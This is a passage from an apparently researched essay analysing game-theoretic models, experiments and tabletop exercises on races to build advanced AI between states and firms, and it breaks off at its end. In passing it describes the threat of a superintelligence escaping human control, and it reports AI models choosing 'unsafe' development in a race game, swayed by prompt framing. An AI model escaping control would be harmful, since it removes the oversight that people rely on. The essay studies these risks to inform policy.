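In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the countries earn returns on ordinary progress. With c = 2 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if a country earns 0.13 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 1.2 more, so restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI is close. It is also unclear why holding back would earn more at all, since the faster country would normally have better products to sell. The condition is easier to meet if any acceleration leads both countries to accelerate for good. In that case, if AGI is unlikely in any one round, mutual restraint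 only has to earn more than a mutual sprint.

I am least confident in the premise that both countries estimate the danger equally. If one puts c at 2 and the other at 5, the first accelerates regardless and the second has to follow. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model.

The LessWrong essay with the threshold W/(W + C) argues the opposite, that the race is a stag hunt for anyone who takes disaster seriously. Its weakness is that it assigns a value of 0 to a world in which nobody builds, as if a pause were permanent and led to nothing. If the pause instead ends in shared control with an expected value of S, after allowing for any remaining risk, the threshold falls to (W − S)/(W + C). When winning is as good as disaster is bad (W = C), a share worth 80% of a win lowers the chance of disaster needed for a stable pause from 50% to 10%. If a party expects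 the pause to end in its own defeat, S is negative and the threshold rises.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the argument for racing against itself. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task) assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and derive three dangers:

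- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- An AI that can defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the very rapid progress needed to get so far ahead would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of such an AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

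In their illustrative example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This is why they believe verification could prevent a race even if it is far from perfect.

A second example in the same paper suggests that much more trust is necessary. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It considers a Chinese victory just as bad, and thinks China is 20% likely to go ahead if America stops. Racing is therefore safer, and stopping would be safer only if America were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. For that threshold to fall to 11%, America would have to believe that racing is almost certain to end in war, loss of control or tyranny. The danger of tyranny may also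 do little to deter decision-makers who expect to be in charge.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present the newest of these models and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and uncontrolled superintelligence harms each state by C, which can be much greater than 1. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control and a winner that paused has none. A lead in capability raises a state's chance of winning, but greater uncertainty about the technology makes the outcome less predictable.

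For two states that are exactly level, their formulas give these results:

| | Only racing is stable | Either can be stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize for winning (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, twice the technological uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

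When C is high enough, a state pauses even if its rival races. None of the payoffs in the RAND report or *The Manhattan Trap* would lead a state to do this. If one state's lead is slightly larger than the speed its rival gains by skipping precautions, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call *subversion*. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

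The model's "moratorium" is strange, however, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, with no risk of disaster. The equations therefore describe two careful competitors and leave out the temptation to race ahead at the end. Shared control would strengthen the result considerably. If a mutual pause led to an equal share worth 0.9, two evenly matched states could sustain it even at C = 0, where a disaster is no worse than losing everything to the rival.

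Roussel and colleagues also argue that states' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, signed by over 30,000 people, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. Both show concern, but not how much a government would concede to a rival because of it.

### The case that a deal would not last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case against relying on an agreement in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and believes that China can compete for it. He thinks a deal to slow down would be unstable because either side could gain so much by breaking it, and each would fear that the other was about to. He would rather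 the United States and its allies built a lead, because he believes that every month of lead leaves more time for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation.

In the worked example, Aschenbrenner's argument means that a lone racer nearly always wins and that half of control is worth little if an authoritarian state has the other half. Even if both are true, a deal could still hold if racing is dangerous enough. At a 60% risk of disaster, the lone racer's payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.36, which is less than the payoff from even a share worth 0.5. The argument therefore holds only if the risk from racing is moderate.

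A comfortable lead may also be less safe than the leader thinks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival will tolerate an American project only if it doesn't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or expects to win. A rival that doesn't understand the stakes gives America no reason to race. A project of this size is very hard to hide. And a rival that expects to win must be close behind, so America would have no lead to use for safety work.

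The speed of progress also matters. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, reports that he finds an eventual agreement between the United States and China more plausible than most people assume. If progress is gradual, governments will see dangerous behaviour in existing systems and won't have to take the threat on trust. If it accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to automate its own research could be effectively many years ahead, the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind. Ord accepts that a deal covering self-improving AI would be harder to reach soon.

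### What a delay costs

Pacing postpones the benefits of powerful AI as well as the dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of other causes. He considers only the interests of existing people. If they have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and give them 1,400, then launching at once raises their life expectancy if the risk of disaster is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

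Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety research reduces it. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 10% of its level each year | Risk falls by 50% of its level each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
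| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The delays are short partly because Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, starting now. Carlsmith uses the actual death rate, about 0.75% a year. Putting that figure into the same model lengthens the best delay in the 20% case from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will face a higher death rate as they age, but still much longer than 8 months.

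Carlsmith also considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. For them, the danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation in the meantime, a risk he puts at about 0.1% a year. On either measure, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects safety research to achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also warns against demanding near-certainty before ending a pause, because the other risks continue during the pause.

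In the worked example, delay does too little harm to overturn the case for sharing. When half of control is worth 0.9, sharing has an expected value of 0.81 and racing alone has 0.63. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, pacing would have to take 33 years longer than racing to erase the difference. At Bostrom's 2.5%, it would have to take ten years longer. Individual leaders may be less patient, since by Bostrom's reasoning the old and the sick have more to gain from hurrying than the young.

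In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research progresses fastest just after AGI-capable systems exist, when researchers can study them and use them to help with the work. The best plan is often to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes. This timing is awkward for rivals, because each would have to hold back when it had a nearly finished system and could win soonest by breaking the agreement.

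## How rivals can hold each other to a safe pace

An agreement that no court or inspector enforces can still hold if each party expects to lose by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit could keep to a safe pace without an enforceable agreement. They can if racing is dangerous enough, but over a wide range of danger they could equally end up racing.

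### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm has a level of capability and chooses at every moment how fast to raise it, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). Its rival sees any change in speed at once. The *safety threshold*, the highest capability level a firm can reach without risk of disaster given current safety knowledge, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate that may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety knowledge catches up with it.

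A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. When both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. When both pace, they advance together at speed g, exactly on the threshold, and each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but with no risk.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, all measured per decade. A firm's own full-speed progress then raises its profit by about 22% a year, and its rival's lowers it by about 10%. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. A steadily growing stream of profit is worth today's profit divided by (discount rate − growth + hazard), so a firm can compare two courses of action by growth minus hazard:

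| Hazard λ | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces while its rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | Only racing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Pacing, but not racing by everyone at all times |

### Why there are two cutoffs

When both firms pace instead of race, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in growth, which is 0.5 here, and avoids the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.5, joint pacing cannot last. A firm that starts racing and never stops will always be level with its rival or ahead of it. It faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much, since a slower rival takes less of its profit. It can therefore secure the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it accept less.

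A leader that paces alone gives up more, because it slows its own progress without slowing its rival's. It loses (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. While the hazard is below that, the best reply to a rival that always races is to race. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the game is therefore a stag hunt again, in which racing and pacing are both equilibria but both firms would prefer the pacing one.

When the hazard is above 1, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. It is then no longer an equilibrium for every firm to race all the time, but pacing still is one. This holds only if one firm is ahead. If the firms are exactly level and only one slows down, the other still pushes capability past the threshold, so the slower firm avoids none of the danger.

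The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

The cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. At λ = 0.4, or 4% a year, the firms race even though they face a one-in-three chance of disaster within a decade. Rapid growth in what AI can earn makes companies willing to accept more danger. If profits responded to capability ten times as strongly, the cutoffs would be ten times as high, and firms would race at any risk up to a 39% chance of disaster in a single year.

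A constant hazard is a simplification, since the danger probably grows as capability moves further beyond what safety research can handle. For that case Fudenberg and Koh define the *effective hazard* as the constant hazard that would make a joint race worth exactly as much as it really is. If R is the value of racing together forever from the safety threshold, divided by current profit, and r is the discount rate, then

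effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

The same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard. In one example, with the values of α, β and g used here, each year of racing adds about 3.2 percentage points to the annual hazard. At a discount rate of 30% a year, the effective hazard is 0.9 per decade, so either outcome can last. At 15%, it would be about 1.26, and universal racing would stop being an equilibrium. The effective hazard is lower at the higher discount rate because impatient firms mostly care about the early years of a race, when racing is still fairly safe. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

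### What a leader does when its rival is behind

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader has to decide whether to let it. If a leader at the threshold paces, its profit stays flat in the example, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's takes away. Once the firms are level, they both pace and their profits grow again. If the leader races instead, it keeps its lead but accepts the danger of racing.

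With λ = 0.75 and a discount rate of 15% a year, the leader lets its rival catch up if its lead is less than about three years of full-speed progress. Closing a gap of that size takes about six years. If the lead is longer, the leader races forever. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a long lead makes the leader more careful. Here the leader has to give up its lead to get a safe partner, so the longer its lead, the more it gives up by holding back. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold paces however far ahead it is.

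A late start also makes restraint harder. If two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold, a pause stops their growth while the danger continues. With λ = 0.75, they pause if safety knowledge needs less than about two years to catch up, and otherwise race forever. With λ = 1.5, they would wait up to about four and a half years. A leader above the threshold also races on when safety is too far behind. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, the leader may race a little further before pausing, because the first steps beyond the threshold add little danger.

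The leader's decision also depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In the example with the rising hazard and a 30% discount rate, suppose the leader is at the threshold and one year ahead of its rival. Racing at once is worth 3.45 times its current annual profit. Letting the rival catch up is worth 3.70 times that profit if the rival then paces, but only 3.40 times if the rival keeps racing, because the leader has then given up its lead for two safe years. The leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to join it. The required probability is low because a leader with a short lead loses little by slowing down.

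### The threat of renewed racing

Firms can also keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other does. Under what game theorists call a *grim trigger*, both keep to the safe pace until either departs from it, and then both race forever. With λ = 0.75 and a 15% discount rate, keeping the pace is worth ten years of current profit and a joint race is worth eight. A firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival sees this and speeds up too, so it ends up with the equivalent of eight years of profit instead of ten.

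A threat works only if the other side believes it. Fudenberg and Koh show that this one is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because a firm whose rival races then does best by racing too. The rule sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as a joint race, which gives the same lower cutoff as before. When the hazard is always above the upper cutoff, the threat is not credible, but the firms don't need it, because a firm that pulls ahead would be better off waiting for its rival.

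The grim trigger has two practical weaknesses. A single false alarm starts a permanent race. And after a real breach, both firms would still gain by returning to the old pace, so a firm may expect its rival to forgive it, which weakens the threat. The pacing equilibrium described earlier is more robust because each firm responds only to current positions, regardless of who broke the rules. If one firm edges ahead, it waits for the other to catch up before they both continue. Rivals designing a real arrangement would do better to copy that rule and respond to a small breach by closing the gap.

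Self-interested firms don't always choose the safest arrangement, either. When firms are patient enough and the hazard is in the middle range, there is also an equilibrium in which they alternate, with one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than by pacing, but the racing firm pushes capability past the threshold and endangers them both. Firms left to find their own form of cooperation might choose this one.

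### When a firm that stops can't start again

*Racing to Ruin* shows what happens without the threat of renewed racing. In that earlier model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, after which it can never resume. Only advancing creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from the technology they have.

Suppose again that α = 2 and β = 1 per decade, and that the hazard rises as the technology advances. When both firms advance, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β, so both would prefer to stop together when the hazard reaches 1. But if one firm stops there, the other still gains at rate α by continuing alone, and the firm that stopped has no way to punish it. Competition therefore keeps both firms advancing until the hazard reaches 2, twice the level at which they would have preferred to stop. At that point neither firm can gain more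 by advancing alone, so the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

For other kinds of profit, Fudenberg and Koh can only set limits on when firms stop. Two firms that see each other's actions stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than a firm would if its rival stood still. In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh predict that if firms could resume after stopping, the threat of doing so could support an earlier and better stopping point. It could also sustain a race beyond the upper limit.

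The result changes if the danger persists after everyone has stopped. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so only the additional hazard from another step gives it a reason to stop. A severe hazard that did not grow with each step would not stop the race. Raising the hazard equally at every level would prolong the race, because a firm that expects to be ruined soon has little to lose. Developers who believe a catastrophe is likely whatever they do may keep racing for this reason. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, waiting eventually makes existing systems safe, so firms have a reason to wait.

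*Racing to Ruin* also considers two firms that are each unsure the other will ever stop, because either may be one that races forever regardless of the consequences. Each firm also learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. When trust is low, no firm stops in any equilibrium and disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, both may stop at once, or neither may stop. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first.

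In the paper's illustrative example, if news takes two periods on average to arrive, moderate trust begins when a firm thinks its rival is about 9% likely to be rational, and high trust begins at about 17%. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because the example is extreme, with stopping together worth more than eight times as much as racing. Quicker news makes it safer to stop first, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so at moderate trust more transparency can make matters worse.

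### How much of the pressure comes from competition

In both of these models a firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but neither gives a realistic size for the two effects. Gan tries to do so for the three laboratories described earlier, by splitting up the *hurdle*, the cut in total hazard that a laboratory demands before it accepts another month of delay. The hurdle is 0.25 percentage points if the laboratories decide together and 33 times as high, or 8.3 points, if they race:

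- 0.25 points because it prefers earlier profits, as the laboratories together would.
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates for all three.
- 7.5 points because an earlier finish improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

The hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a head start matters. With Gan's value of κ, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 55% of the time.

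The 7.5 points depend on an assumption rather than a measurement of real companies. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses κ so that the model produces that share. The contest for the prize accounts for whatever the other two parts can't explain. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the hurdle falls to 1.7 points and the contest supplies only about one of them. In both cases, concern for earlier profits and neglect of the danger to others do not by themselves explain racing that fast.

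The length of the period also affects how much of their computing power the laboratories put into research. If κ stays the same, they put in 95% when the period lasts 9 or 12 months at full speed instead of 18, and 33% when it lasts 36 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month spent at a dangerous level carries more risk, and a laboratory has more reason to get through quickly.

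Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold. This seems to contradict *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because Gan's model has each laboratory choose a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research for the whole period, so the others can't respond if one breaks the pledge. Restraint by one laboratory still has some effect. If one of the three cuts its research to the level that would be best for all, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

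Real companies can see some of what their rivals do and can change course within months, so their situation probably falls between the two models. Gan's figures suggest how strongly a company may be tempted to speed up, and therefore how severe its rivals' response has to be to deter it.

The contest would also disappear if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and any laboratory's research would advance the whole industry and raise the danger for all. In the model, laboratories would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

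### How far the assumptions hold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms. With a third that erodes profits in the same way, the lower cutoff would fall to (1 − g)(α − 2β), which is 0 in the example. When all three race there, the rivals' progress cancels out everything a firm gains from its own, so any danger at all makes joint pacing better than racing. More firms therefore needn't weaken the motive for restraint, but they do weaken trust, because one defector is enough to restart the race. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to keep to the pace, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

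The least realistic assumption is that the safety threshold is known. Nobody can state the highest level of capability that current safety methods can handle. If two firms' estimates of the hazard fall on either side of the lower cutoff, the more optimistic firm will force a race, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. A shared method of estimating the hazard may therefore encourage restraint as much as a promise to slow down. Pacing may also be hazardous, in which case only the difference between the two hazards matters. If pacing carries a hazard of 0.3, racing must carry at least 0.8 before pacing can last.

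The threat of renewed racing is strongest when rivals have equal top speeds. Suppose one firm has less computing power and can reach only three-quarters of its rival's top speed. The faster firm would pull steadily ahead in a race, so the hazard needed to make it choose pacing rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The slower firm would prefer to pace whatever the hazard. A country that restricts its rival's supply of chips gains an advantage in the race but also weakens the threat that could have kept both countries to a safe pace.

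The model also requires a disaster to hit both firms. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), by contrast, only the winner gets a prize and the risk falls on the company that takes it, so a careful company has less to fear from a reckless rival. For loss of control of AI, a shared disaster is more plausible. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A state with high enmity is a harder case, because in the model a firm that falls behind always earns something.

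Finally, the argument assumes that no firm ever wins for good. A lead raises profits, but the laggard stays in business and can always catch up if the leader slows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive strategic advantage support this assumption. If they are wrong, and some level of capability lets the leader take everything, the threat fails close to that level, because a firm that can get there before its rival reacts has nothing to fear from the reaction. The grim trigger sustains permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every later level of capability. If both firms foresee a final sprint, restraint can therefore break down early, as it does in a launch race. The longer a firm can speed up in secret, the earlier that sprint can begin. A binding agreement on how to share control at the decisive level would remove much of the reason to sprint.

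## What people and AI models do in experimental races

In the race models, developers work out their best choices and expect their rivals to do the same. Researchers at Teesside University in Britain and the Université Libre de Bruxelles tested how people actually choose, using a simple race that takes a few minutes to play online.

Two players each run a company. In every round, each chooses safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and companies that are level split the prize. Companies also earn points in each round. Each gets 1 point if both choose safe development and 2 if both choose unsafe development. If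 they choose differently, the unsafe company gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6.

Unsafe choices add to a company's risk of a setback, which it faces only if it wins or ties for first place. A company that suffers the setback loses everything it has earned in the race. The risk is 10%, 60% or 90% for a company that is unsafe in every round, depending on which version of the game the pair plays, and half that for a company that is unsafe half the time. A loser keeps its round payments however unsafe it was.

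If each player picks one kind of development and keeps to it, a player's average payoff in points is:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. The other two versions are stag hunts, in which being safe is the better choice only if the rival is safe too. But players can also switch between safe and unsafe during the race. Against a rival that is always safe, a player who is unsafe for just one round finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one round carries a risk of only about 7%. Developers in a launch race have the same incentive to be unsafe briefly in order to finish first.

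### How people chose

The 340 people who finished the experiment had a mean age of about 28, and 44% were from South Africa. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The race models are consistent with this, because with fixed strategies both safe and unsafe play are equilibria at either level. The higher rate at 10% is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. The researchers added that version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in rates is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

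Before the race, each person showed their attitude to risk by choosing one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time chose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe move by the rival. Fudenberg and Koh's threat of renewed racing depends on this kind of response. However, the effect may be smaller than it looks, because some pairs may be more reckless than others from the start. In the main analysis, if a player has just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival raises the chance that the player chooses unsafe development next from 50% to 65%. In a second analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of recklessness, the chance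 rises only to 57%, and the effect falls just short of statistical significance.

The researchers also conclude that falling behind pushes people towards unsafe development. Their regression supports a narrower claim. The table below uses its coefficients to show how a player's position changes the chance of an unsafe choice, for a player who would choose unsafe half the time when level:

| Choices in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
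|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

After a round in which both players chose safe development, players who were behind took more risks and players who were ahead took fewer. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a comfortable lead makes a team more careful, and Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, in which the laggard races and the leader waits. The pattern reversed after players had made an unsafe choice themselves. This may be because people who often choose unsafe development tend to get ahead and keep choosing it. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

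### A loser who is safe from the winner's accident

In this experiment, one company's accident never harms the other, whereas in Tan's model it ruins both.

The difference is large enough to reverse a player's incentives. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival is always unsafe. A player that is also always unsafe ties for first place and gets 7 points on average. If it is safe in the first round and unsafe after that, it finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk and gets about 17 points. The winner gets only 12, so the player does better by losing. If the winner's accident also wiped out the loser's earnings, the loser would get less than 2 points instead of 17.

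The experiment didn't include a shared disaster, so it can't show whether people facing one would be more likely to launch because they expect to be ruined anyway, as Tan predicts, or to hold back because everyone shares the danger. It also can't show how enmity affects risk-taking, since every pair competed for the same prize and strangers on the internet have little reason to dread each other's success.

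The small stakes are another limitation. Someone who gambles £2 for fun might be far more careful with a company, or might take more risks if losing the race would end their career. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to each other than about how much risk they would accept.

Players also saw each other's choices and progress after every round. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, so a version with delayed information would match real laboratories more closely.

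### How AI models played the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven AI models, most of them small and inexpensive, in the two-player race, with each model playing against copies of itself. Two of the paper's authors also ran the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The share was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

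The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices for five of them, together with the human figures and the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn more:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
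| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these AI models show the sudden switch to safe play that the evolutionary model predicts. The Gemini models do play more safely as the risk rises, while the two small GPT models hardly respond to it. Each figure for an AI model comes from only ten races, so small differences mean little.

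Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with the level of risk. It chose unsafe development almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its overall average implies that it was mostly safe at 60% too. Among strategies that never change during a race, this pattern is the best for two identical players, because the payoff when both are unsafe is slightly higher than when both are safe at 10% risk, and much lower at the higher levels. But Claude Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which is an unusually easy partner to coordinate with, so the result is little evidence of what it would do against a reckless rival.

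People played in much more varied ways than any model. An algorithm that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed three of them in 95% of its games, and the two Claude models almost always followed two, both of which begin with both players choosing the safe option. On average, GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which best predicts what people do next, hardly helps to predict what the model does. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in how much its choices followed its rival's.

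The wording of a model's instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. The researchers told models that they were playing for an executive with a certain attitude to risk. In the seven models they tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A government that used such a model to plan its race strategy might therefore get advice that reflects its own attitude to risk.

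It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game with different stories. Changing the story changed Qwen's choices when P meant safe but not when Q did. A stronger model may well do better on both tests, but until someone checks, its choices in a race are hard to interpret.

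### Races with more than two companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups, again against copies of themselves. Their shares of unsafe choices were:

| | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe far more often here than in the two-player race, but this may not be due to the third competitor, because the researchers did not run a matching two-player version and the payments also change with the size of the group. When every company is safe, each earns 1 point per round in a group of two, 0.33 in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five. Safe development therefore pays less as companies join, whether or not competition changes their attitude to risk.

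These races therefore can't show which of the economists' models is right about the effect of extra competitors. Gan predicts that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on their number. To test that, an experiment would have to add players while holding the shared danger fixed, and this game has no shared danger.

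Position in the race had no consistent effect. When the researchers didn't describe an executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When they described a bold executive, it did so 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. The likely reason for the higher rate when leading, as with people, is that a company that keeps choosing unsafe development ends up in front. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in every position.

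### Simulation games with governments and companies

Tabletop exercises include much that these experiments leave out, such as negotiation, treaties, espionage and war. In one, *Intelligence Rising*, people play the leaders of states and AI developers. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours and usually has four teams representing governments, such as China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The designers also built an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

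Facilitators of 43 games over four years report that players repeatedly reached international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. These observations are useful, but they can't show how often real rivals would cooperate. It is also hard to know what caused an agreement, because the facilitators did not assign groups at random to different conditions.

In one published playthrough of an AI race game, the United States sponsored an international agreement, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, broke it and pursued AGI alone. The other players united against the United States. China, which had a large lead in hacking ability, launched cyberattacks and struck Alphabet's headquarters with conventional weapons. Alphabet was left with a single attempt at AGI, decided by a dice roll, and it failed. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar danger, in which a rival attacks a project before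 it can succeed.

Sometimes the designers build cooperation into the game. A participant in an AI Futures tabletop exercise described one game in which the American leadership was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expected real leaders to be, and led an agreement to pause for as long as possible. In another game, China had the worried and competent leadership, and the participant thought afterwards that it should have pushed harder for an early deal. The agreement in the first game shows what might happen if a government already wanted a pause, but not whether a government would want one.

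People who volunteer for a game about the dangers of an AI race also know what lesson to expect. They may cooperate because that seems to be the lesson, or start a war because it makes a better story, and they risk no real company or country either way. Such games are more useful for finding moves that the formal models miss. Those models treat a state and its companies as a single player, so they cannot represent a company breaking an agreement that its own government sponsored.

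## How alignment research changes the incentive to race

In the experimental races, the designers decided how dangerous unsafe development was, and the players could only respond. Real developers can reduce the danger through alignment research. But danger is also one of their main reasons to hold back, so the same research may change how fast they want to go. An advance in alignment can have up to five effects, and they push in different directions:

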